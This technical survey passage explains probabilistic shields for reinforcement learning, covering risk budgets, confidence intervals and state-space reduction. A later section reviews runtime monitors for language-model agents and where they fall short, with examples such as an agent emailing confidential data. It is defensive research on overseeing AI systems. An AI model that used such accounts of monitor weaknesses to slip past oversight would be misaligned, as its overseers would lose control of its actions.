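Longer episodes slow the online shield down. On the small drone grid, it checked 2,200 choices per second with episodes of 10 steps and 300 with episodes of 200 steps. Even at the slower rate, each check takes less than 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots but not for every controller.

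The constructed shields needed at most 500 MB of additional memory, while the classical shield needed at most about 11 MB. Memory use depends more on how varied the agent's histories are than on the size of the model. For example, the online shield needed 432 MB for the small drone grid and 99 MB for the large one. In the power-management task, the memoryless shield needed 27 MB, compared with 391 MB for the offline shield.

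With a limit of 0.20, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps in most cases. The main exception was the greedy agent on the small drone grid.

### A risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number q to every state. This is the agent's remaining allowance, the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state that it may still have from there. The robot starts at the entrance with q = λ = 0.15. At each step, the agent picks a probability x(a) for every action a and an allowance α(t) for every state t that could come next. The shield accepts this if

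Σₐ x(a) Σₜ P(s, a, t) × α(t) ≤ q

and α(t) ≥ β(t) for every state t, where β is an inductive upper bound on the minimal risk. The first condition means that the average of the new allowances is no larger than the old one. The second prevents the agent from promising a lower risk than it can achieve. A bad state needs an allowance of 1, because its minimal risk is 1.

At the entrance, the goal needs no allowance and a crash needs 1. Suppose β is equal to the minimal risk. The largest allowance that the robot can give the ledge then depends on its first step:

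| First step | Condition | Allowance on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × α(ledge) ≤ 0.15 | 0.0556 |
| Careful | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × α(ledge) ≤ 0.15 | 0.1327 |

A fast step on the ledge needs an allowance of 0.10. After a careful start, the robot has 0.1327 and can move fast immediately. After a fast start, it has only 0.0556. If it moves fast with probability x and otherwise carefully, it needs at least

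x × 0.10 + (1 − x) × (0.01 + 0.50 × 0.02) = 0.02 + 0.08 × x,

so x can be at most 0.444. This is the same 4/9 that the optimistic shield would permit.

The allowance can grow during a crossing. If the robot has an allowance of 0.0556 on the ledge and takes a careful step, it can raise the allowance to 0.0911 when the step leaves it on the ledge. If it is still there after a second careful step, it can raise the allowance to 0.1622, which is enough for a fast step. These increases are possible because the robot gives no allowance to crossings that have already reached the goal, which leaves more for those that continue.

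The budget also corrects the optimistic shield's error with a random start. If the robot moves fast at the entrance with probability 0.7, the condition leaves it an allowance of about 0.080 on the ledge. It can then move fast there with a probability of at most 0.75, which keeps the total risk to 0.15 instead of 0.1684.

The agent gains nothing by declaring an allowance it plans to exceed. The allowance it declares for the next state becomes the limit there, and the shield checks the agent's next choice against that limit.

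### Why the total stays within the limit

The safety theorem applies to every policy of the enlarged model that picks its next step from the current state and allowance. The risk of such a policy never exceeds its current allowance, so its risk from the start is at most λ. This holds during training too, however little the agent has learned.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. In a state that is not bad, the probability of reaching a bad state within 0 steps is 0, which is at most q. Suppose the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is never more than the current allowance. The probability for n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability for the remaining n steps. This is at most the average of the new allowances, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds without a step limit.

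The agent also needs an acceptable choice at every step. Because β is inductive, the agent can always take the action with the lowest risk according to β and give each next state t the allowance β(t). The average of these allowances is then at most β(s), and the agent's allowance in s is always at least β(s).

In the original model, the resulting policy has memory because it has to keep track of q. It needs only this one number, however many steps the agent has taken.

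### How much reward the agent can still earn

If β is exactly the minimal risk, the budget does not exclude any safe policy. For any safe policy, the agent can declare each state's allowance to be the policy's actual risk from there on. The average of these risks is the current risk, so the first condition holds. The best policy in the enlarged model therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one, even if that policy uses memory. The best safe policy may need memory because later rewards usually count for less, while a crash counts the same at any time.

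In practice, β is slightly too high. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward approaches the optimum as β approaches the minimal risk, if some policy has a risk strictly below λ. The robot meets this condition, since its minimal risk of 0.0396 is below the limit of 0.15. If the limit were exactly 0.0396, any overestimate at the entrance would put β above it, and the shield could not start.

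In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the loss for a given β. Let e be the largest error in β, and suppose that the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B. The loss is then at most

2B × e / (e + λ − β(start)).

For the robot, the upper bounds after four updates of interval iteration are 0.03 on the ledge and 0.0592 at the entrance, so e = 0.0196. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, then B = 1 and the loss is at most 0.355. This guarantee is weak, but more updates improve it quickly. With an error of 10⁻⁶, the loss is less than 0.00002.

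These results are about the best policy in the enlarged model, which a learning algorithm still has to find. The search is harder because the agent now picks allowances as well as actions. A neural network also needs a fixed set of outputs, while the permitted probabilities change with the allowance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that every permitted choice is a mixture of choices that each involve at most two actions. The network outputs two actions, and the shield gives the first as much probability as the allowance permits. On the ledge, with an allowance of 0.0556 and the pair "fast, careful", the agent would move fast with probability 0.444.

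### Tests against other learning algorithms

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They compared this combination with PPO alone and with two algorithms that try to learn the safety requirement. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts its weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep each change to the policy within the safety limit.

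| Task | States | Risk limit | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Bombs in a 9 × 9 grid | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Bombs in a 15 × 15 grid | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
| Crossing lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | more than 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

In the streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and may use the fast download mode in at most half of the steps. In the grids, the agent sometimes moves in a random direction other than the one it chose. For Pac-Man, the shield's model again contains only what matters for safety.

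The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It learned to collect almost the full reward in the bomb and lava grids. In most tasks it learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO.

The two lava tasks, called bridge crossing, were the exception. Unshielded PPO learned almost immediately to go straight up, which is the quickest route but too risky. The shielded agent had to find the bridge in one version and a path around the lava in the other, which took much longer. It still needed no more than 100,000 steps in any task.

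PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety requirement, but neither earned a high reward in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were the cause and raised them all to 0.5, with 3 runs per task instead of 10. Both algorithms still failed to converge within a million steps in the lava tasks and the larger bomb grid. In the smaller bomb grid and the streaming task, PPO-Lagrangian did not find the best policy, while CPO found it at roughly the permitted risk but much more slowly than the shielded agent.

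This comparison favours the shield, because it had the exact probabilities of everything that matters for safety, while the other algorithms had to learn from unsafe behaviour. The comparison confirms that such knowledge is valuable, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the knowledge and how much from the budget. It would have been useful to also compare the shield with a δ-shield that had the same knowledge.

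### A budget without a model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, replace the model with a neural network that estimates the lowest achievable future cost of each action. The limit applies to the expected total cost, where later costs count for less by a factor γ per step. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the expected cost is at most the budget plus

2Δ / (1 − γ).

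With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the extra term is 0.2, which is more than the robot's limit of 0.15. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the estimates are very accurate, which they usually are not early in training.

ProSh also divides the budget in a simpler way. The agent assigns an allowance to each action, and a fixed rule then sets the allowance for each possible next state to that state's estimated minimal cost plus a surplus that is the same for all of them. In the hall, both rooms would get an allowance of 0.5, so the robot could take the fatal action half the time in each room but could not take it every time in the left one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the method can reach the best reward only for environments without randomness, where each action has one possible next state.

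They tested it on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. In the two speed-control tasks, the agent always stayed within its cost limit. In the two tasks where it had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a few early violations. In the two where it had to reach a goal past hazards, it occasionally exceeded the limit. The only method that was safe in the last two tasks earned almost no reward.

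### Comparing the two methods

| | Constructed shield | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact probabilities | exact probabilities of everything relevant to safety |
| Data | a log, or earlier episodes | none beyond the model |
| Agent | any agent, including a finished one | an agent that also picks allowances |
| Stored while running | all permitted histories and choices | the current allowance and β for every state |
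| Safety | risk of at most λ in each episode | risk of at most λ from the start |
| Permissiveness | approaches one saturated shield | every safe policy, if β is exact |

The budget has the stronger guarantee because the agent supplies information that a constructed shield never receives. In the hall, the agent can use its whole allowance in the left room today and in the right room tomorrow. A constructed shield that has permitted the fatal action in the left room can't move that permission to the right room unless the designer starts again with a new log. If the agent's task changes, its old behaviour may already have used up the risk that the new task requires.

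A constructed shield is easier to attach to an existing controller because the controller does not have to do anything new. The designer could also attach a risk budget to such a controller by dividing the allowance with a fixed rule, but the shield would again depend only on the history and the proposed choice, and it could no longer permit every safe policy.

The budget is usually the better choice for a new agent that has to learn anyway, if the longer training is acceptable. A constructed shield may lose little with a finished controller that behaves much the same every day, because the shield needs to permit only that controller's policy.

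## Building a shield when the transition probabilities are unknown

The guarantees so far apply to the real robot only if the probabilities in the model's table are right. For most systems, a designer has to estimate these probabilities from data, and the estimates will be somewhat wrong. The designer can allow for this by giving each probability a range and building the shield for the worst values in those ranges.

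### From counts to intervals

Suppose the designer makes the robot move fast at the entrance n times and counts the crashes. The share of trials that end in a crash is an estimate of the crash probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent observations, this estimate is off by at most

√(ln(2/δ_T) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ_T. Here δ_T is the error probability that the designer allows for this one transition. The estimate plus or minus this half-width is a confidence interval. In the table below, δ_T is 0.01, exactly one trial in ten ends in a crash, and the ledge's minimal risk of 0.02 is already known.

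| Trials | Interval for a crash | Worst-case risk of fast | Shield with limit 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 0.2628 | 0.278 | blocks |
| 1,000 | 0.0485 to 0.1515 | 0.168 | blocks |
| 10,000 | 0.0837 to 0.1163 | 0.134 | permits |
| 100,000 | 0.0949 to 0.1051 | 0.123 | permits |

The worst-case risk uses the upper end of the interval. After 1,000 trials, this risk is 0.1515 + 0.8485 × 0.02 = 0.168, so the shield blocks fast movement, although the true risk is 0.118. The shield starts to permit fast movement after about 2,500 trials, of which about 250 end in a crash. Running these trials costs little in a simulator, but the crashes would be expensive with real robots.

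The robot's model has nine transitions, and each needs an interval. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent (the union bound). If each interval is wrong with probability at most 0.01, all nine are right with probability at least 0.91. To be 99% sure of the whole model, the designer would set δ_T to 0.01/9. Larger models need a much smaller δ_T, but the intervals widen slowly because δ_T appears inside a logarithm. With a million transitions and the same overall confidence, the half-width after 1,000 trials is 0.098 instead of 0.051.

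Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide intervals for probabilities close to 0 or 1. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the counts, are often much narrower. For 100 crashes in 1,000 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.077 to 0.127. With this interval, the worst-case risk of moving fast is about 0.144, so the shield would permit it on the same data.

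### The worst probabilities in each interval

An interval MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a range of probabilities. It stands for all the MDPs whose probabilities lie within these ranges. Let w(s) be the minimal risk of state s under the worst of these probabilities. For a bad state, w(s) = 1. Otherwise

w(s) = min over actions a of max over p of Σₜ p(t) × w(t),

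where p can be any probability distribution that fits the intervals for a in s. The agent picks the action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the probabilities.

Value iteration works as before, except that each update also has to find the opponent's best choice. The update first gives every successor the lower end of its probability interval. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and raising each one to its upper end until none is left.

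Suppose the designer also has to estimate the outcome probabilities of a careful step on the ledge, and each outcome occurs exactly as often as expected in 10,000 trials. The half-width is 0.0163 for all three probabilities.

| Outcome | Interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| crash | 0 to 0.0263 | 0.0263 |
| ledge | 0.4837 to 0.5163 | 0.5000 |
| goal | 0.4737 to 0.5063 | 0.4737 |

The lower ends add up to 0.9574, which leaves 0.0426. In the worst case, 0.0263 of this goes to the crash and the rest to staying on the ledge. A robot that always moves carefully on the ledge then has a worst-case risk of 0.0263/(1 − 0.50) = 0.0526, more than two and a half times the true 0.02.

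Uncertainty about the ledge's transition probabilities also affects the entrance. After 10,000 trials at the entrance, the worst-case risk of fast movement was 0.134 when the ledge's probabilities were known. When they are estimated, the risk is 0.1163 + 0.8837 × 0.0526 = 0.163, so the shield blocks fast movement again. Small uncertainties add up along a run, so a long task can need much more data than one would expect from looking at any single step.

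### Shields from a fixed dataset

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds an interval shield from records of an existing controller. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to find a better policy from such records alone, without trying out actions. The designer must know which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible.

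The shield permits an action if, under the worst-case transition probabilities, the agent can reach a target safely with probability above 1 − θ. If no action passes this test, it permits the safest ones, as the shield of Brorholt and colleagues does.

The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the test has a true risk of at most θ. Here δ is the error probability for all the intervals together. The theorem assumes that every state has an action that passes, so it does not cover the fallback rule. The shield ignores past risk, so the total risk can exceed θ even if all the intervals are right.

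Hoeffding's inequality justifies intervals centred on the observed frequencies, but the implementation by Galesloot and colleagues centres them on smoothed estimates, which are pulled towards equal probabilities for all outcomes. The difference disappears as data accumulate, but with little data it can be large, and the stated confidence may then be too high.

The experiments tested the shield with two learning algorithms. SPIBB copies the old controller wherever the dataset has too few examples of an action, and DUIPI penalises actions with uncertain value. The tests covered four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment and an overall confidence of 90%.

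| Task | States | θ | What the agent must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 0.2 | five trap states |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 0.2 | drifting over a waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 0.2 | holes in slippery ice |
| Pac-Man | about 118,000 | 0.01 | two randomly moving ghosts |

The shielded versions earned more reward on average than the unshielded ones when the datasets were small, and usually about the same when they were large. The gain was larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the ten worst of the 1,000 shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

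These results are weaker evidence about safety because Galesloot and colleagues infer it from the reward, which is negative only for unsafe states. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but the risk may still be θ or higher when the average is positive.

The limit in Pac-Man was also very strict for this method. If an action can lead straight to an unsafe state, its worst-case risk includes the half-width of that transition's interval. Reducing the half-width to 0.01 takes more than 26,000 examples of that action in that state when δ_T = 0.01, and a model of this size needs a far smaller δ_T, which requires even more examples. The fallback rule must therefore have made many of the decisions near the ghosts. The theorem does not explain why the shield evidently helped there.

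More data can even lower the reward of the old controller when it runs behind the shield. As the intervals narrow, the shield permits more actions, including some that are riskier than those it permitted before. Galesloot and colleagues kept θ fixed and found it hard to choose a value that suited both small and large datasets.

### Limiting the total risk with estimated probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend their risk budget to intervals. The agent still declares an allowance for every possible next state, but the average of these allowances must now stay within the current one under the worst probabilities. For the robot after 10,000 fast trials at the entrance, with the ledge known again, the condition is

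0.1163 × 1 + 0.8837 × α(ledge) ≤ 0.15.

After a fast start, the allowance on the ledge is at most 0.0382, compared with 0.0556 when the probabilities are known exactly. This limits the robot's probability of moving fast there to 0.23 instead of 0.44.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the total risk stays within λ for every policy that follows the budget. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* similarly notes that its shields remain provably safe with a learned model if there is a guarantee on the model's accuracy.

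The guarantee now combines a 95% confidence, which refers to the data, with a limit of 0.15 on the probability of a crash in each crossing. The designer has up to a 5% chance of collecting misleading data, and a shield built from such data may have any level of risk. Before the designer collects the data, the probability that a later crossing ends in a crash is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1925. Repeating the crossing does not average out the error from misleading data, because every crossing uses the same shield.

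Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider the case where the designer does not know which transitions are possible. No amount of data can prove that an outcome never observed is impossible, since it may be very rare. They therefore assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Once the lower ends of the probability intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, any other outcome can be ruled out. If the minimum is 0.01, ruling out a third outcome of fast movement at the entrance would take about 106,000 trials with Hoeffding's intervals.

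The tests covered two versions each of the media-streaming, coloured-bomb and Pac-Man tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. They compared the method with the same budget shield built from point estimates instead of intervals. The interval shields met the safety requirement in every test where one existed, while the point-estimate shields often missed it with few or moderate numbers of samples. With very few samples, the intervals were so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case, so no shield existed. As the number of samples increased, the reward approached that of a shield built from the exact probabilities.

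Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a 6% risk of violation per episode, so the case for safety rests mainly on the theorem. The method needs a simulator that can start in any state, or some other source of samples for every action, including dangerous ones.

### Shields that change during learning

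Without such a simulator, the agent has to collect the data while it learns. Brorholt and colleagues start with a shield based on no data. While the agent learns by Q-learning, a program counts the transitions the agent experiences. After every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities and builds a new shield. The designer still has to know which transitions are possible.

They compare three kinds of estimate: Hoeffding's intervals, a single smoothed value for each probability, and a wide starting interval that is treated like a small number of earlier observations. They use the third by default. If the interval starts at nearly 0 to 1 and counts as ten observations, then after 100 crashes in 1,000 trials it runs from 100/1,010 to 110/1,010, or from 0.099 to 0.109. This is about a tenth as wide as Hoeffding's interval, so a shield could permit fast movement much sooner.

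If the true crash probability is 0.10, the narrow interval built from 1,000 trials contains it only about 40% of the time. All three kinds of estimate approach the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action, but only Hoeffding's intervals have a known confidence with a finite amount of data. Each new shield relies on intervals that could be wrong, so the confidence for a whole training run is lower than for a single update.

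A worst-case shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would loosen it. At first every untried action looks dangerous, so the shield blocks most of them and learns nothing more about them. Brorholt and colleagues try two remedies:

- An optimistic shield uses the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. After 1,000 fast trials at the entrance, it would assume a crash probability of 0.0485 and permit fast movement.
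- The agent takes a random action 5% of the time, and the shield does not restrict these actions.

Either remedy weakens safety during training. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent almost certainly takes at least one random action, and the theorem about permitted actions does not apply to random actions. When Brorholt and colleagues let the shield restrict random actions too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks.

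They trained agents in 21 configurations and repeated each 100 times. The table gives the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe under the default worst-case shield with θ = 0.05 and a lookahead of 100 steps.

| Task | States | Danger | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | another plane that changes altitude at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | a predator towards which the agent slips | 4.4% |
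| Sinkholes | 400 | holes between goals of different value | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping | 0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | being dragged into a gravity well | 4.0% |

During training, agents with adaptive shields committed about as many violations in most tasks as agents with a shield built from the exact probabilities. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes in the gravity task and 40.1% at the crossroads, although the agents received penalties for violations. Shielding reduced the agents' reward. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent earned 30.35, the agent with the exact shield 19.86, and the agent with the adaptive shield 8.27.

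The aircraft task exceeded the 5% threshold. The shield mostly used its fallback rule because the other plane's random movements were hard to estimate. The agent also tended to find a mediocre route early and gather most of its data there. This data narrowed the route's intervals and made it look safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. Assuming the worst about unfamiliar actions can therefore make an agent less safe if the familiar ones are not very good.

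More frequent updates did not consistently help. In the aircraft task, updating every 250 episodes produced a final policy that was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% when updating every 2,000. In the sinkholes task, the reward was highest with updates every 500 episodes.

### Risks beyond the lookahead

A shorter lookahead h can save computation. Brorholt and colleagues varied h and measured the reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

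| Lookahead h | Crossroads: reward / unsafe | Gravity: reward / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the final policy is just as unsafe as without a shield. By the time the lookahead reaches the danger, the agent is already on the road and has no safe action left. A lookahead of 100 steps covers the whole road, so the shield blocks the dangerous road at the crossroads.

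The risk is probably concentrated near the end, although Brorholt and colleagues describe it as present at every step. If it were spread evenly, the first 75 steps would carry a risk of about 32%, and the shield would have blocked the road.

In the gravity task, safety improves gradually as the lookahead h increases, while the reward falls. More data about the transition probabilities cannot compensate for a lookahead that is too short, because the guarantee covers only the next h steps from each state.

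### Uncertain sensors and learned world models

Sometimes the designer knows how the system moves but not how reliable its sensors are. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled examples to estimate a perception system's error rates, with confidence intervals. Since the shield cannot observe the true state, it tracks a set of beliefs about that state that fit the observations so far. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, every action the shield permits meets a lower bound on safety for a limited number of steps.

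Other systems have no suitable list of states. An agent that sees only camera images can learn a world model, which is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. The network also predicts how this list will change. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced latent shielding, in which the shield simulates possible futures inside the world model and blocks actions that seem likely to cause a violation, so it doesn't need a hand-made model or known transitions.

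*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this into a more general method. It simulates the learned policy in a world model, DreamerV3, to estimate the probability of a violation in the near future. The paper proves probabilistic bounds rather than the strict guarantees of classical shields. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends these bounds to continuous states and actions.

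Running more simulations brings the shield's estimate closer to the world model's crash probability, but it doesn't correct errors in the world model. By Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.01, 10,000 simulated fast steps would give the world model's crash probability to within 0.0163. But if the world model has learned 0.10 and the true probability is 0.30, the shield's estimate will still be about 0.10 however many steps it simulates. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* acknowledges that latent shielding does not guarantee safety in the real environment, because that depends on how faithful the learned model is.

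Some methods bound this error. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a finite latent MDP alongside the policy and gives a high-probability bound on the difference between the policy's values in the latent MDP and the real environment. With a bound of 0.02, a computed risk of 0.118 would mean a true risk of at most 0.138. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) provides safety guarantees that hold indefinitely for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

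### Markov chains from the records of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next, such as which file to read or which email to send. The transition probabilities of such an agent are unknown, but its past runs leave records, called traces. Several recent systems estimate a Markov chain from these traces and intervene when the computed risk is too high.

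*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts how often one combination of facts follows another and adds one to the count of every transition that makes sense, so that rare transitions do not get probability 0. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

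ProbGuard's chain has no separate actions because it combines the environment with the agent's habits, so the computed risk is the risk if the agent goes on behaving as it did in the traces. The action risk that a shield uses is instead the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible after the action. ProbGuard's approach makes sense for predicting violations, but a new language model or a changed prompt can make the chain obsolete even if the environment stays the same. A warning may also change the behaviour that the chain describes.

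Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

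Stopping the agent is safer than warning it, but at the strictest threshold the agent finishes only about one task in ten. With warnings, it still finishes most of the tasks it would complete without intervention, but it can ignore them, so unlike a shield they do not enforce safety.

In tests on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven simulated scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe test drives and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

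The statistical guarantee does not yet hold for the experiments, because Wang and colleagues used only 30 traces for each driving scenario and household task. They calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 traces per driving scenario to be 95% sure that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 for a stronger guarantee that covers all properties of the chain. With 30 traces, even a direct estimate of the share of unsafe runs would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.25.

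Collecting more traces does not test the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. If an agent behaves differently an hour after reading a misleading message, and no fact in the state records the message, the chain's probabilities will be wrong however many traces it is based on. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover such errors.

This assumption fails a statistical test on the traces in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which come from 357 runs of an agent on 40 office and programming tasks. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules map each state to one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary moves up these levels, although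 each step may look harmless alone.

The next level depended on earlier levels as well as the current one. Using two levels instead of one to predict the next level raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. But a monitor based on two levels detected exactly the same share of violations as one based on a single level, so the simpler chain was kept.

In the chain, every agent left alone eventually causes a violation, because "violated" is the only final state and the chain has no state for a finished task. The robot would also crash with probability one if we removed the goal from its model and kept it moving. In the actual traces, only 3% of the debugging runs and 4% of the system-administration runs led to a violation. Interventions are sensibly based on the probability of a violation within five steps.

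Their monitor caught 94.7% of the violating test runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. It uses a separate chain for each type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs led to violations, so a rule that flagged every run of these two types would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The detection rate therefore gives little evidence that the chains themselves help. They may still help to decide when to intervene, which the simple rule cannot do.

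TraceToChain, the program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), adds checks that the other two systems lack. It fits a chain with separate final states for success and failure, tests whether one step of memory is enough, and gives uncertainty intervals for its results. On seven sets of controlled traces, its predicted success rates were within 0.053 of those in held-out runs. It has not yet passed such a test on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks. A chain that fails the tests should not be used to set a threshold, but passing them does not prove that the chain is right.

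The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour during operation and applies probabilistic model checking to it. This can help when the behaviour changes, but each new estimate is still based on limited data.

If a correct model of the environment is available, we don't need to estimate the agent's behaviour from traces. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the language model a description of each state it can reach, records the action it picks, and builds the resulting Markov chain for the model checker Storm. The result is exact for that environment and policy, provided the language model always gives the same answer in the same state. Querying the language model takes most of the running time, so the method suits small environments.

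Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, avoid a different assumption, that detectors fail independently. Agents often rely on detectors that sometimes fail, such as filters for personal data. If two filters each miss 5% of cases, both miss only 0.25% when their errors are independent, but 5% when they fail on the same cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold for every possible correlation between errors. These bounds still depend on each detector's error rate, which someone has to measure.

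## Keeping the computation small enough

The model also has to be small enough to analyse. The robot's model has only four states, but two robots on separate ledges have 4 × 4 = 16 combined states, and ten have 4¹⁰, or about a million. If each of the ten also has a battery with ten charge levels, the number rises to 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

Pac-Man shows how quickly the number of states grows. In a maze with 200 positions, Pac-Man and four ghosts can be arranged in 200⁵ ways. Any of the five can be next to move, which gives 5 × 200⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹² states. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, and 126 dots bring it to about 10⁵⁰. Value iteration stores at least one number per state. At eight bytes per number, that takes 8 terabytes even for 10¹² states.

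### How PRISM and Storm store a model

Users of the model checkers PRISM and Storm write a short program with variables and rules for changing them, and the model checker works out the states and transitions. It can store the result in two main ways.

A sparse matrix stores only the transitions with positive probability. If a model has a million states, two actions per state and three possible successors per action, the matrix has six million entries, compared with 2 × 10¹² in a full table.

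A decision diagram represents each state as a series of bits and works like a flow chart. Each node checks one bit, and each end point holds a value, such as a probability. Identical parts of the chart are stored only once. For example, 40 switches have 2⁴⁰ states, or about 10¹², but a diagram for "at least one switch is on" needs only 40 nodes, one for each switch. Decision diagrams work best for models with a regular structure. During value iteration, however, almost every state may get a different value, which leaves few identical parts to combine.

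*The Probabilistic Model Checker STORM (Extended Abstract)* (2016) recommends sparse matrices for small and medium-sized models and decision diagrams for gigantic ones. Storm can also combine the two. It can merge states that behave alike without changing the computed probabilities. If the ten robots are identical and the requirement is that none of them crashes, only the number of robots in each place matters, which reduces the million states to 286.

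Comparisons with PRISM have favoured Storm. *A storm is Coming* (2017) compared Storm's methods with their counterparts in PRISM and found Storm faster in most cases, most consistently with sparse matrices. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a 2019 competition with 100 problems, Storm solved more of them than the other general-purpose tools and was generally faster. Storm's developers wrote both papers, and the competition's organisers deliberately named no winner.

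The competition two rounds later turned to harder problems. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, describe 19 tools and find that support for basic problems is mature, while support for games with chance and for agents with incomplete information is still at an early stage. Storm, which could not check LTL formulas in 2020, took part in this competition's LTL category. Tempest, a tool built on Storm, adds support for turn-based games and computes shields.

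### Reductions that keep the guarantee

Jansen and colleagues could not analyse the full model of Pac-Man, so they reduced it in several steps. Leaving out the dots cuts the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The guarantee still holds because, for any sequence of moves by Pac-Man, the ghosts behave the same way in both models and catch him with the same probability. If the ghosts sped up when few dots were left, the model would have to include the number of remaining dots, though not their positions.

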